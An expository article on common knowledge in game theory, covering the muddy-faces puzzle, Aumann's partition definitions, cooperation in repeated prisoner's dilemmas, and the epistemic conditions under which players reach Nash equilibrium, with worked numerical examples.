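# Common knowledge in equilibrium models of repeated cooperation, and what bounded-rationality models put in its place

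## What do common knowledge and repeated cooperation mean in game theory?

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. It offers a well-known explanation of cooperation between people who care only about their own payoffs. If they expect to meet again, each has a reason to treat the other well now, because the other can retaliate later. Game theorists model this relationship as a repeated game and the cooperation as an equilibrium of that game. An equilibrium is a set of plans, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own plan.

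These explanations usually assume that both players know which game they are playing, that each knows the other knows it, that each knows the other knows that they know it, and so on without end. Game theorists call this common knowledge. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have argued for half a century over how much of it the explanations need and whether people could ever have it. Some have built models of bounded rationality, in which people make decisions with limited reasoning, memory, attention or calculation, to try to explain cooperation while assuming less common knowledge.

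### Knowing a fact and hearing it announced

The standard illustration of common knowledge is a puzzle that the mathematician J. E. Littlewood published in 1953, noting that it was already well known. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), some friends at a picnic get barbecue sauce on their faces. Nobody can see her own face. Suppose that exactly two diners, Ann and Bob, are messy. The cook announces that at least one person has sauce on her face and promises to keep ringing the dinner bell until all the messy diners have wiped their faces. Nobody moves at the first ring, but Ann and Bob both reach for a napkin at the second.

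Ann can see sauce on Bob. If her own face were clean, Bob would see only clean faces, conclude from the announcement that he was the messy one, and wipe his face at the first ring. He doesn't, so Ann concludes that her face must be messy too. Bob reasons the same way about his own face. The same argument takes three rings with three messy diners, four with four, and so on.

Ann and Bob could see each other's faces, so they both already knew what the cook told them, yet his announcement made a difference. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, study the same puzzle with muddy children in place of messy diners. They prove that without the father's announcement, no child would ever work out that their own face was muddy, however often he repeated his question. Before the cook speaks, Ann knows that somebody is messy. But for all she knows,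 her own face is clean, in which case Bob sees no sauce at all. So she does not know that Bob knows somebody is messy until the cook says so in front of everybody. Halpern and Moses point out that the information would have been useless if the father had taken each child aside and told them without the others noticing.

The difference also matters for coordination. Lederman (2017), in *Common Knowledge*, discusses an example in which a professor asks each student to write down the name of a US state. Everyone wins $10 if they all write the same state and it isn't the one they are in. If she first tells the whole class that she grew up in Maine and that it is lovely in the fall, the students have an obvious answer. If she instead whispers this to each student, adding that she is telling nobody else, every student still knows about Maine, but none has any reason to expect the others to write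 it.

### Three definitions

A group has mutual knowledge of a fact when everyone in it knows the fact. Second-order mutual knowledge means everyone also knows that everyone knows it, and each further order adds another "everyone knows that". Common knowledge is mutual knowledge at every finite order.

On this scale, Ann and Bob start with mutual knowledge of order one that somebody is messy, and they need order two to clean up. Halpern and Moses show that, in general, a group with k messy faces has order k − 1 before anyone speaks and needs order k to solve the puzzle. In a 2025 lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Ball used the case of three students who all wear red hats and cannot see their own. They have mutual knowledge of order two, but not of order three, that at least one hat is red. He suggested that the puzzle confuses people because they can follow one level intuitively,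 already have trouble with two, and by three or four can barely tell mutual from common knowledge.

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, gave a definition of common knowledge that avoids checking an endless list of conditions one at a time. It starts with a set of states, each a complete description of whatever is in question. Each person's information divides the states into cells. The person learns which cell contains the true state but cannot tell the states within that cell apart. An event is a set of states, and a person knows an event if every state in the cell she learns belongs to it.

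A four-sided die is rolled, and the possible states are 1, 2, 3 and 4. Ann learns only whether the roll was low or high, so her cells are {1,2} and {3,4}. Bob learns whether it was the lowest number, the highest or in between, so his cells are {1}, {2,3} and {4}. The true roll is 1, and the event is {1,2,3}, "the roll was not a 4".

- Ann knows the event at 1 and 2, and Bob knows it at 1, 2 and 3. Both know it at 1 and 2.
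- For order two, both must know that the roll is in {1,2}. Ann knows this at 1 and 2. Bob knows it only at 1, since at 2 he cannot rule out 3. That leaves state 1.
- For order three, both must know that the roll is in {1}. Ann never does, because she cannot tell 1 from 2. That leaves no states.

So at state 1 the event is mutual knowledge of order two but not of order three. Ann knows that the roll was not a 4, and she knows that Bob knows it, but she does not know that Bob knows that she knows it. For all Ann knows, the roll might have been 2. If it were 2, Bob would think it might be 3, and if it were 3, Ann would think it might be 4.

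That last sentence describes a walk from state 1 to state 4 in which each step stays within somebody's cell. Aumann calls a state reachable if there is such a walk to it from the true state. An event is common knowledge exactly when it contains every reachable state, because each "knows that" in the list of conditions corresponds to one step of the walk. From state 1, two steps get no further than state 3, and a third reaches state 4. Aumann's formal version uses the finest partition that is coarser than both players' partitions, which he calls their meet. An event is common knowledge if it contains the cell of the meet that holds the true state. For Ann and Bob, the meet has a single cell, {1,2,3,4}, so their only common knowledge is that somebody rolled a die.

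Now suppose someone truthfully announces in front of both Ann and Bob, "it was not a 4". This removes 4 from Ann's cell {3,4}, so her cells are now {1,2} and {3}. Bob's are {1} and {2,3}, and no walk from state 1 leads to 4 any more. The event {1,2,3} has become common knowledge, though Ann still can't tell 1 from 2 and Bob, at state 1, has learned nothing new about the die.

The remaining definition builds on an idea of the philosopher Gilbert Harman, which Jon Barwise made precise in 1988. Common knowledge of an event E is the largest event X that consists of exactly the states in which everyone knows both E and X itself. Mathematicians call such an X a fixed point. X appears in its own definition, but it is easy to check whether a given event satisfies the condition. After the announcement, {1,2,3} does, because at each of those states Ann and Bob both know that the roll is one of the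 three. Before the announcement, {1,2,3} fails because Ann doesn't know it at 3, {1,2} fails because Bob doesn't know it at 2, and {1} fails because Ann doesn't know it at 1. That leaves only the empty event, which always satisfies the condition, so the definition has to specify the largest X. The circularity also fits the picnic, where the diners' situation consists partly of everyone's being aware of that situation. When each person's information forms a partition, as here, all three definitions pick out the same events.

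Aumann showed that if two people start from the same prior probabilities, and their present probabilities for some event are common knowledge between them, then those probabilities must be equal. Mutual knowledge is not enough, and his counterexample can be shown with the same die. Ann again learns only whether the roll is in {1,2} or {3,4}, Bob learns only whether it was a 4, and both are asked for the probability that it was a 1 or a 4. If the roll is 1, Ann answers 1/2, as she would after any roll, and Bob answers 1/3. Each knows the other's answer. But Bob thinks the roll may have been a 3, and after a 3 Ann would not know whether his answer was 1/3 or 1. They can go on disagreeing because Bob does not know that Ann knows his answer.

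Two unresolved points in these definitions recur in arguments about games. First, Aumann's set-up implicitly treats each person's information partition as common knowledge. He thought this did not restrict the model, since a full description of a state already includes what each person learns in it. Second, writers use "knowledge" differently. Halpern and Moses require that what people know be true, while Lederman notes that economists often say "common knowledge" when common belief or common certainty would do. Lederman also distinguishes the formal concept from public information, his term for the felt openness of a public announcement. Most writers start by assuming that the two coincide, but the example of the whispering professor does not settle whether they do, because a longer whisper about who has told what to whom may puzzle students, and perhaps it is their puzzlement that makes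 the fact seem less open.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Hume was perhaps the first to make explicit a point related to common knowledge, when he argued in 1740 that people can coordinate only if they know what to expect of one another. Thomas Schelling came closer in 1960 with the example of a couple who lose each other in a department store, where each tries to guess where the other will guess that they will go. Morris Friedell gave the first mathematical analysis of common knowledge in a 1967 technical report, published in 1969. David Lewis's book *Convention*, also from 1969, gave the first full philosophical analysis. Aumann's partitions followed in 1976. Lewis later called the term "common knowledge" unfortunate because his account did not guarantee that the shared belief would be knowledge, or even true.

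### Cooperation in a game that goes on

The game at the centre of the theory of cooperation is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Take as a running example the version with these payoffs to Ann (Bob's are the mirror image):

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | 1 | −1 |
| **Ann defects** | 2 | 0 |

Ann gets 1 more by defecting, whatever Bob does. A player is rational if she chooses what maximises her expected payoff given her beliefs. Two rational players who meet once will both defect and get nothing, though they could have had 1 each if both had cooperated.

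In *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) rescale the payoffs of every prisoner's dilemma to a common form. They subtract the joint-defection payoff from all four payoffs, then divide by the difference between the original joint-cooperation and joint-defection payoffs. Joint cooperation then has a payoff of 1 and joint defection has a payoff of 0. Two numbers, g and l, describe the remaining payoffs. A player who defects on a cooperator gains g on top of the 1 from joint cooperation, and a player who cooperates with a defector loses l. In the running example, g and l are both 1.

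When players meet repeatedly, each play of the game is a round, and the whole sequence with one partner is a supergame. After every round, another follows with probability δ, called the continuation probability. At δ = 3/4, a supergame lasts four rounds on average, but players never know during a round whether it is the last. A payoff one round ahead counts for δ times its face value because that round may not happen, and a payoff two rounds ahead counts for δ². The same calculation applies to an endless game between impatient players who discount future payoffs by a factor of δ per round, so theorists use the two interpretations interchangeably.

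A strategy for a repeated game specifies a move after every possible history of play. Grim trigger is the strategy of cooperating until either player defects, then defecting forever. A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if each is a best reply to the other.

Suppose Bob does. If Ann cooperates throughout, she collects 1 in every round, and her expected total is

1 + δ + δ² + δ³ + … = 1/(1 − δ).

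If she defects in the opening round, she gets 1 + g straight away. Bob then defects for ever, her best reply is to defect as well, and she earns 0 in every later round. Cooperating is at least as good when

1/(1 − δ) ≥ 1 + g, or equivalently δ ≥ g/(1 + g).

Ann cannot do better by waiting to defect, because every round with no earlier defection presents the same choice as the first. In the running example the threshold is 1/2. At δ = 3/4, cooperation is worth 4 to her and defection 2. At δ = 1/4, cooperation is worth only 4/3, so she should defect. In raw payoffs the threshold is (T − R)/(T − P), where T is the payoff to a lone defector, R the payoff for joint cooperation and P the payoff for joint defection. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), an experiment that pairs people with AI players, uses this form, and its threshold is 0.35.

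The players would be willing to carry out the punishment. After a defection, each expects the other to defect forever, so a player who went back to cooperating alone would just lose l. Game theorists call an equilibrium subgame perfect when, as here, the strategies remain best replies after every history, including those the players never expect to see.

The threshold does not depend on l, the loss from being the lone cooperator, because Ann will never be in that position if Bob is certain to use grim trigger.

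### Too many equilibria

The same reasoning shows that it is also an equilibrium for both players to always defect, at every value of δ and in every repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose Bob defects in every round no matter what Ann does. If Ann cooperates in some round, she gets −1 instead of 0 in that round, and Bob's later moves don't change. Her best reply is therefore to defect in every round, and the same is true for Bob if Ann always defects.

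Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, discuss a prisoner's dilemma in which the players defect in every round of any equilibrium if the discount factor δ is below 1/2. At exactly 1/2, many other equilibria appear, including grim trigger. The general result, known as the folk theorem, is that any feasible set of average payoffs can arise in an equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game if every player gets more than a certain floor and the players are patient enough. A player's floor is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold that player when the player replies as well as possible.

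In the running example the floor is 0, since anyone can secure at least that by always defecting. The feasible averages are all the mixtures of the four outcomes in the table. Suppose Ann and Bob both cooperate in three rounds out of every four, and in the fourth Ann defects while Bob cooperates. Over a long stretch Ann averages 1.25 a round and Bob 0.5. Although Ann exploits Bob in every fourth round forever, this too is an equilibrium if δ is close enough to 1, because Bob would do worse by refusing to follow the pattern.

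The proof of the basic version uses a generalised grim trigger. Everyone follows the prescribed path until one player strays, and from then on the others hold that player to the lowest payoff they can force. If players are patient enough, no one-time gain from straying outweighs this punishment. In some games, however, the punishment also hurts the punishers, who may then be unwilling to carry it out. James Friedman avoided this problem by having the players revert to an equilibrium of the one-shot game. That suffices in the prisoner's dilemma, where joint defection is the one-shot equilibrium and also gives each player the lowest payoff the other can force. For other two-player games, Fudenberg and Maskin have both players punish each other for a fixed number of rounds and then return to the path. With three or more players, they need an extra condition on the payoffs that makes it possible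 to reward the punishers.

Economists have not been entirely happy with this abundance, which Jean Tirole, quoted by Dal Bó and Fréchette, called "an embarrassment of riches". The theory shows that selfish players can cooperate permanently, but it also allows permanent defection and scheduled exploitation, so it gives Ann no reason to expect Bob to cooperate.

### How sure does a cooperator have to be?

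Ann's practical problem becomes clearer if the choice is cut down to two strategies, grim trigger and always defecting. At δ = 3/4 her expected totals for the whole supergame are:

| | Bob uses grim trigger | Bob always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann uses grim trigger** | 4 | −1 |
| **Ann always defects** | 2 | 0 |

Ann now wants to match what Bob does, so this is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, where defecting is better whatever he does. Dal Bó and Fréchette remark that with a high enough δ an infinitely repeated game is in a way a coordination game, like the one in which Schelling's couple try to end up on the same floor. Even when both players understand the game perfectly, they can still doubt which strategy the other will use, which is called strategic uncertainty.

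Let p be the probability Ann gives to Bob's using grim trigger. If she uses it too, she expects p/(1 − δ) − (1 − p)l, because against a constant defector she loses l in the opening round and gets 0 afterwards. If she always defects, she expects p(1 + g). Grim trigger is the better choice when

p ≥ l / (1/(1 − δ) + l − 1 − g).

In the running example, δ = 3/4, so this is 1/(4 + 1 − 2), or 1/3. Ann should cooperate if she thinks the probability that Bob will cooperate is at least 1/3.

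The threshold for p falls sharply as δ rises. At δ = 1/2, where grim trigger first becomes an equilibrium, p has to be 1, so any doubt about Bob makes defection better. At δ = 2/3, the threshold is 1/2. Game theorists then call cooperation risk dominant, meaning here that grim trigger is a best reply to a partner who is equally likely to play either strategy. At δ = 9/10, the threshold is 1/9.

The belief Ann needs also depends on l, the loss from being the lone cooperator. If l rises from 1 to 8 while δ stays at 3/4 and g at 1, grim trigger is still an equilibrium, with the same threshold of 1/2 for δ. But Ann now needs to be 80 per cent sure that Bob is playing grim trigger too. Dal Bó and Fréchette use this belief threshold to measure how fragile cooperation is, and it is much more informative than knowing only whether cooperation is an equilibrium. However, real players have more than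 two strategies to choose from, and the calculation ignores partners who forgive a defection, or who cooperate for a while and then defect.

It also takes p as given, and it isn't obvious where p should come from. Bob faces the same table, so he will use grim trigger only if he gives a probability of at least 1/3 to Ann's doing so. What Ann should believe about Bob therefore depends on what she thinks he believes about her, which depends on what she thinks he thinks she believes. This is the diners' ladder again, with a probability at each rung. The assumption of common knowledge is attractive because, if Ann and Bob had common knowledge that both would use grim trigger, it would settle every rung at once.

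### Common knowledge of what?

Writers who assume common knowledge may mean common knowledge of different things. Geanakoplos (1992), in *Common Knowledge*, treats common knowledge of events, of actions, of optimising behaviour and of rationality as separate hypotheses, each with its own consequences for economic behaviour. For repeated cooperation, common knowledge of the game, of the players' rationality and of their strategies are worth distinguishing.

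The game includes the payoffs, the value of δ, and what each player sees of the other's past moves. Textbooks and courses most routinely assume that the game is common knowledge; Ball told his students at the end of term that they had been relying on this assumption without ever defining it. Aumann went further in 1987, writing that whatever the model, it must be common knowledge or the analysis is incoherent. He later retracted this in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995), whose theorems assume much less.

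Common knowledge of rationality means that Ann and Bob each maximise their expected payoff given their beliefs, each knows that the other does, each knows that the other knows this, and so on. Even with common knowledge of the game, this demanding condition does not determine whether they choose grim trigger or constant defection. Suppose that at δ = 3/4 Ann uses grim trigger because she is sure that Bob will, and she believes that he is sure she will too. Bob always defects because he is sure that Ann will, and he believes that she is sure he will too. Neither has made a mistake in reasoning, and neither doubts the other's rationality at any level. In the first round Ann cooperates and Bob defects, so she gets −1 and he gets 2. Both then defect until the supergame ends.

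Ann and Bob don't know each other's strategies, and a number of theorists have taken common knowledge of strategies to be part of what equilibrium means. Aumann and Brandenburger collect examples, among them David Kreps and Robert Wilson, who wrote in 1982 that a Nash equilibrium supposes that the strategies are common knowledge among the players. This is a strong assumption in a repeated game, because a strategy includes what a player would do after histories that never occur, and the moves people actually see reveal only a small part of it. If Bob has cooperated for a hundred rounds, he may be using grim trigger, or he may be someone who would have cooperated whatever Ann did. Ann can't tell which from the record, and whether she would gain by defecting in the next round depends on the answer.

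## Does a Nash equilibrium require common knowledge?

The traditional argument that a Nash equilibrium requires common knowledge is based on a regress. Ann plays her part in the equilibrium because Bob plays his, he plays his because she plays hers, and so on without end. Common knowledge of both strategies would cover every step, which is why it can seem necessary for equilibrium. Aumann and Brandenburger, who had both written similar things before, agreed that the regress sounds related to common knowledge but called the connection "murky".

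In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of Schelling's department store, a couple, Liz and Robert, face the same regress when they choose which floor to search. Common knowledge that both will go to the second floor would end the regress, but this shows only that common knowledge is sufficient, not that it is necessary. If Robert sees Liz step out of the lift on the second floor and start looking around, he can join her without any opinion about what she expects him to do.

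### What common knowledge of rationality rules out

Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, and Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, argued that rationality alone does not oblige players to choose Nash equilibrium strategies. Both worked with a wider class of strategies, which they called rationalizable. A strategy is rationalizable if it is a best reply to some belief about what the other player will do, and that belief gives weight only to strategies that are themselves best replies to a belief of this kind, and so on. Brandenburger and Dekel (1987), in *Rationalizability and correlated equilibria*, describe rationalizability as what follows if the players have common knowledge of the game and of each other's rationality "(and nothing more)".

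To find the rationalizable strategies, cross out every strategy that is not a best reply to any belief, then do the same with the smaller game that remains, and continue until nothing more drops out. Suppose that Ann and Bob, at δ = 3/4, can use grim trigger, always defect, or try a double-cross, which means cooperating in the first round and defecting ever after. Ann's expected totals are:

| | Bob uses grim trigger | Bob always defects | Bob double-crosses |
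|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann uses grim trigger** | 4 | −1 | 0.25 |
| **Ann always defects** | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| **Ann double-crosses** | 2.5 | −1 | 1 |

The average of the top two rows is 3, −0.5 and 1.125, which beats the bottom row in every column. So whatever Ann believes about Bob, either grim trigger or constant defection gives her more than the double-cross, and if she is rational she won't try it. If Bob knows that she is rational, he can rule it out too. But the process stops there, because grim trigger and constant defection are each the best reply to themselves, so both survive however many levels of knowledge about rationality we add.

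This is why common knowledge of rationality could not rule out Ann's using grim trigger against a Bob who always defects. The difficulty doesn't arise in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, because cooperation is eliminated at the first step and Ann needs to know only that Bob has the same two moves.

### What two players have to know

Aumann and Brandenburger begin by observing that if each player is rational, knows her own payoffs and knows what the others will choose, then their choices form a Nash equilibrium. This follows from the definition, since each player is making a best reply to what the others actually do. In a game between Ann and Bob, Ann has to know Bob's strategy, but she doesn't have to know that he knows hers, or even think he is rational.

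They illustrate the point with a coordination game in which Rowena and Colin get 2 each if both choose C, 1 each if both choose D, and nothing otherwise. In the example, both choose D, and each knows that the other will. However, Rowena assigns a probability of 1/2 to Colin's being unsure of her choice and thinking C and D equally likely. If he were unsure in this way, he would expect 1 from choosing C and only 1/2 from choosing D, so choosing D would be irrational. Rowena therefore thinks Colin is equally likely to be rational or irrational. Their choices still form an equilibrium, the worse of the two on which they could have coordinated.

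Players are seldom certain what others will do, so the main theorems concern conjectures. A player's conjecture is the probabilities she assigns to the other players' possible choices. Game theorists had long allowed for mixed strategies, in which a player picks a strategy at random with chosen probabilities. Aumann and Brandenburger adopt a newer view, in which each player picks a definite strategy and the mixture describes the other players' uncertainty about which one.

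Theorem A in Aumann and Brandenburger's "Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium" applies to two-player games. If each player knows the game, knows that the other is rational and knows the other's conjecture, then the two conjectures form a Nash equilibrium.

The proof starts with any strategy that Bob thinks Ann might use, meaning one to which his conjecture gives positive probability. Bob knows Ann's payoffs, her conjecture about him, and that she is rational. The strategy must therefore be a best reply to her conjecture, because otherwise Bob would be giving positive probability to something he is sure she won't do. By the same argument, every strategy Ann thinks Bob might use is a best reply to his conjecture about her. The two conjectures therefore meet the definition of an equilibrium in mixed strategies, with each player's conjecture serving as the other player's mixture.

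The theorem rules out some conjectures in the running example. Suppose that Ann and Bob choose between grim trigger and constant defection at δ = 3/4, and that Ann thinks Bob is equally likely to do either. She expects 1.5 from grim trigger and 1 from defecting. If Bob knows her conjecture, he can be certain that she will use grim trigger, and then he will use it too. But Ann knows Bob's conjecture and knows that he is rational, so she can work this out and can't think that he is equally likely to do either. Only three pairs of conjectures are consistent with the theorem's assumptions. Each player is certain that the other will use grim trigger, each is certain that the other will defect, or each assigns a probability of 1/3 to the other using grim trigger.

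In the earlier case, where Ann was sure Bob would play grim trigger and Bob was sure Ann would defect, Bob didn't know what Ann expected of him. If he had known, he would have realized that she was about to cooperate, and he would have earned 4 by cooperating instead of 2 by defecting. Knowing this one fact about her beliefs would have helped him more than infinitely many levels of knowledge about her rationality.

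Theorem A's conclusion is about conjectures, however, and does not always determine what the players do. When each player assigns probability 1/3 to the other playing grim trigger, both strategies are worth 2/3 to each of them. Ann may then cooperate while Bob defects, although their conjectures are in equilibrium. Dekel and Siniscalchi (2015), in *Epistemic Game Theory*, a survey of what players' beliefs about each other imply for their play, list among the field's insights that Nash equilibrium is best interpreted as a property of beliefs. For a theory of cooperation, it is a real limitation that Theorem A does not guarantee equilibrium play in general. Play is certain to be in equilibrium if both players are rational and each has only one best reply to her conjecture.

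Aumann and Brandenburger assume that each player has finitely many actions. A supergame with no fixed end allows infinitely many strategies, so their theorem as stated covers Ann and Bob only if they choose from a finite menu, such as the two or three strategies above. The theorem also treats the choice of a strategy for the whole supergame as one move. The resulting Nash equilibrium need not be subgame perfect, so knowing each other's conjectures does not guarantee that the players would carry out the punishments in their plans.

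The condition that each player "knows the game" depends on Aumann and Brandenburger's assumption that everyone automatically knows her own payoffs. Dekel and Siniscalchi allow for players who may not, and they report a 2010 result by Liu that the players then need second-order mutual belief in the game, though not common belief. First-order belief would not be enough because Bob could know that δ is 3/4 but suspect that Ann thinks it is 1/4, in which case he should expect her to defect.

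These assumptions are much weaker than common knowledge. Tan and Werlang reached Theorem A's conclusion for two players in 1988, but they assumed common knowledge of the payoffs, the conjectures and rationality, whereas Theorem A assumes only that each player knows them. When Aumann withdrew his claim that the model must be common knowledge, Brandenburger withdrew a similar one he had made with Ken Binmore in 1990. Aumann and Brandenburger still describe players with a formal system of possible beliefs, which they treat as common knowledge, but they regard it as a language for talking about the situation and write that "there is nothing about the real world that must be commonly known".

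### Why a third player makes a difference

With three players, Rowena and Colin may disagree about what Matt will do, and then it isn't clear whose conjecture should count as Matt's part of the equilibrium. Conjectures are also more complicated, because each covers pairs of actions by the other two players. Matt may think that Rowena's and Colin's actions are correlated even if they choose separately.

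Theorem B deals with both difficulties by making stronger assumptions. It assumes that the players have a common prior, so their probabilities differ only because their information differs. It also assumes that they all know the payoffs and know that everyone is rational, and that their conjectures are common knowledge. Then any two players have the same conjecture about a third, and these shared conjectures form a Nash equilibrium.

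When the common prior is restricted to the states in which the conjectures are common knowledge, Rowena expects the same of Colin and Matt in every remaining state, whatever she does herself. Her action therefore carries no information about theirs under that prior. The same holds for Colin and for Matt, so the three actions are statistically independent. Because all the conjectures come from one prior, Rowena and Colin must also agree about Matt. The reasoning of Theorem A then applies.

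Aumann and Brandenburger's Example 5.2 shows that even mutual knowledge of a high order can't replace common knowledge. Rowena and Colin play matching pennies. Each chooses heads or tails, and Rowena wins 1 if the choices match, while Colin wins 1 if they don't. A third player, Matt, chooses West or East, which doesn't affect the other two. West gives him 3 if their choices match and 0 if they don't, while East gives him 2 regardless. In the only equilibrium, Rowena and Colin are each as likely to choose heads as tails. West would then give Matt 1.5 on average, so he chooses East.

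The players' beliefs can be modeled with a ticket numbered 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities 9/13, 3/13 and 1/13. Rowena and Colin both see the number, and whatever it is, their four possible combinations of heads and tails are equally likely. Matt learns only a clue, which is the ticket's number if Rowena's and Colin's choices match and one less if they differ.

| Matt's clue | What it could mean | Chance of a match | Value of West | Value of East |
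|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ticket 1, choices differ | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | Ticket 1 and a match, or ticket 2 and no match | 3/4 | 2.25 | 2 |
| 2 | Ticket 2 and a match, or ticket 3 and no match | 3/4 | 2.25 | 2 |
| 3 | Ticket 3, choices match | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Suppose the ticket is a 2 and Rowena and Colin both choose heads. Matt's clue is 2, so he thinks the probability of a match is 3/4, and he chooses West. Rowena and Colin know that his clue is 1 or 2. Either clue would lead him to the same conjecture, so they know what it is. Matt knows their conjectures too, because on ticket 2 or 3 they both expect him to choose West, and each thinks the other is equally likely to choose heads or tails. Everyone is rational in every state, so rationality is common knowledge, and the game is common knowledge too. The players have a common prior, and any two of them assign the same probabilities to the third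 player's choice. Yet Matt chooses West, expecting 2.25, whereas in the equilibrium he would choose East and get 2.

Matt doesn't know that Rowena knows his conjecture. As far as he knows, the ticket could be a 3. In that case she would think his clue might be 3 too, and a clue of 3 would make him certain of a match. With more tickets, the players could have mutual knowledge of the conjectures to any finite order and still not be in equilibrium. In another example, Aumann and Brandenburger show that even common knowledge of the conjectures isn't enough if the players have no common prior.

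So common knowledge has a different role in the theory from the one the regress suggested. The regress is about two players and their strategies, and two players don't need common knowledge. Three or more need common knowledge of their conjectures, which makes those conjectures agree and removes correlations like the one in Matt's conjecture. Aumann and Brandenburger point out that if one assumes agreement and independence, mutual knowledge suffices for any number of players. They found that version less interesting, and thought independence a dubious assumption.

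### How much further can the assumptions shrink?

Later work has weakened the conditions of Theorem B. Barelli (2009), in *Consistency of beliefs and epistemic conditions for Nash and correlated equilibria*, replaced the common prior with a condition he calls action-consistency. A common prior rules out any bet that everyone taking part would find attractive, including bets on people's private thoughts, which nobody could settle. Action-consistency rules out such bets only on events that people can verify. With it, Barelli could also weaken the common knowledge condition. Bach and Tsakas (2014), in *Pairwise epistemic conditions for Nash equilibrium*, went further by imposing conditions on only some pairs of players. Their working paper, *Pairwise interactive knowledge and Nash equilibrium*, describes the main replacement as pairwise common knowledge of conjectures. Under their conditions,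 the players need not all believe each other rational.

*Epistemic conditions for Bayesian Nash equilibrium, and common knowledge of rationality* (Polak, 1997) shows that if payoffs are common knowledge, as they are in most applications, Aumann and Brandenburger's conditions imply common knowledge of rationality too, so the original theorem assumes more than it appears to. The reason is clearest in Theorem B. When conjectures are common knowledge, so is the list of actions that anyone thinks possible, and every action on the list is a best reply to a conjecture that everybody knows. Bach and Tsakas's weaker conditions do not imply common knowledge of rationality.

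*Equilibrium Play Without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) drops even the assumption that each of two players knows the other is rational. It starts with a rule that marks some of each player's actions as plausible, in the full game and in every smaller game made by removing actions. The rule is rational if, for each player, a single belief about the opponent justifies all of that player's plausible actions. It satisfies inheritance if plausible actions stay plausible when implausible ones are removed. In almost all two-player games, a rule that satisfies inheritance is rational exactly when the actions it marks as plausible are those the players use in some Nash equilibrium.

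Suppose that such a rule marked grim trigger as Ann's only plausible strategy and constant defection as Bob's. Grim trigger is implausible for Bob, so we can remove it from his options. By inheritance, grim trigger must remain plausible for Ann. But Bob can now only defect, so grim trigger gives Ann a payoff 1 lower than defecting would. The two conditions therefore exclude the mismatch that common knowledge of rationality allowed.

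It's less clear that Brandl and Brandt have avoided assuming knowledge of the other player's mind. Their players share one rule about what is plausible for each of them, which is close to having conjectures in common. Some games also have no rule that meets both conditions, and the argument does not extend to three players, because their conjectures can disagree or be correlated, as Aumann and Brandenburger found. When a game has several equilibria, as the game between grim trigger and constant defection does, the conditions allow any of them. Brandl and Brandt say that the choice among them is a matter of convention.

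### Where could the players' expectations come from?

All of these theorems assume that the players already have expectations, but Ann's problem is how to form them. David Lewis's answer in *Convention* was precedent. If a phone call drops, and the caller rang back the last time this happened, both people have a reason to expect the same again, and each can see that the other has that reason. Over time a whole population may settle on one way of solving its coordination problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a Lewis-convention as an equilibrium that people follow because they have common knowledge of the game, of their rationality, and of their intention to follow that equilibrium and no other.

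Precedent can tell Ann what to expect without giving her all of that knowledge. If everyone she has heard of in Bob's position used grim trigger, she has good evidence about Bob, and she can act on it without asking what he thinks she thinks. The preliminary observation requires nothing more, provided that Bob has equally good evidence about her and both are right. In his doctoral thesis, *Uncommon Knowledge*, Harvey Lederman argues more broadly that simpler beliefs explain coordination better than common knowledge does. Lewis's higher levels may still help explain why people would stick to a convention if they began to wonder about each other, but the theorems don't require them for a two-person equilibrium.

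In a repeated game, Ann cannot learn how partners treat a defector from a precedent in which nobody defects, just as she cannot learn it from Bob's hundred rounds of cooperation. Precedent does not have this weakness in the telephone example.

Aumann and Brandenburger suggest statistics as another source. A woman buying a car may know the salesman's figures on how customers bargain, and so know his conjecture about her. They add that they don't want to make too much of this story, and the running example supports their caution. Suppose Ann and Bob have read the same survey, which reports that 80 per cent of people in their position use grim trigger, and each adopts this figure as a conjecture. Grim trigger is then the only best reply. If they also know each other to be rational, each should be certain that the other will use it, which contradicts the 80 per cent conjecture. A survey can supply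 conjectures that fit with known rationality only if it happens to report an equilibrium, and we would still need to explain how the people surveyed reached that equilibrium.

A shared signal can also coordinate players, as a precedent does. Suppose Ann and Bob both check the weather before their supergame, and use grim trigger if it is sunny and defect throughout if it is raining. Neither gains by ignoring the weather if the other follows it. This is a simple case of Aumann's correlated equilibrium. In general, each player sees a signal, which may be private, and responds to every signal with a best reply given what it reveals about the others. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the players' choices are independent.

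In 1987 Aumann proved that if the players have a common prior and are rational in every state of the model, the overall pattern of their choices is a correlated equilibrium. Correlated equilibrium is a weaker prediction than Nash equilibrium but a stronger one than rationalizability. Let a be the probability that Ann and Bob both use grim trigger, d the probability that both always defect, and b and c the probabilities of the two mismatches. Each player will use grim trigger only if they think the other will use it with probability at least 1/3, and will defect only if they think that probability is at most 1/3. These requirements amount to b ≤ 2a, c ≤ 2a, b ≤ d/2 and c ≤ d/2. Since the four probabilities add up to 1, the mismatches can have a total probability of at most 4/9. A common prior also prevents Ann from being certain that Bob will use grim trigger when he is about to defect, which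 common knowledge of rationality permitted.

Without the common prior, most of this gain disappears. Brandenburger and Dekel showed that if each player may have her own probabilities for the signals, correlated equilibrium allows exactly the payoffs that rationalizability does. The common prior therefore aligns the players' expectations, but it is about as hard to explain as those expectations were. Dekel and Gul, in *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*, were dissatisfied with justifications of Nash equilibrium from players' knowledge partly because they doubted the common prior assumption.

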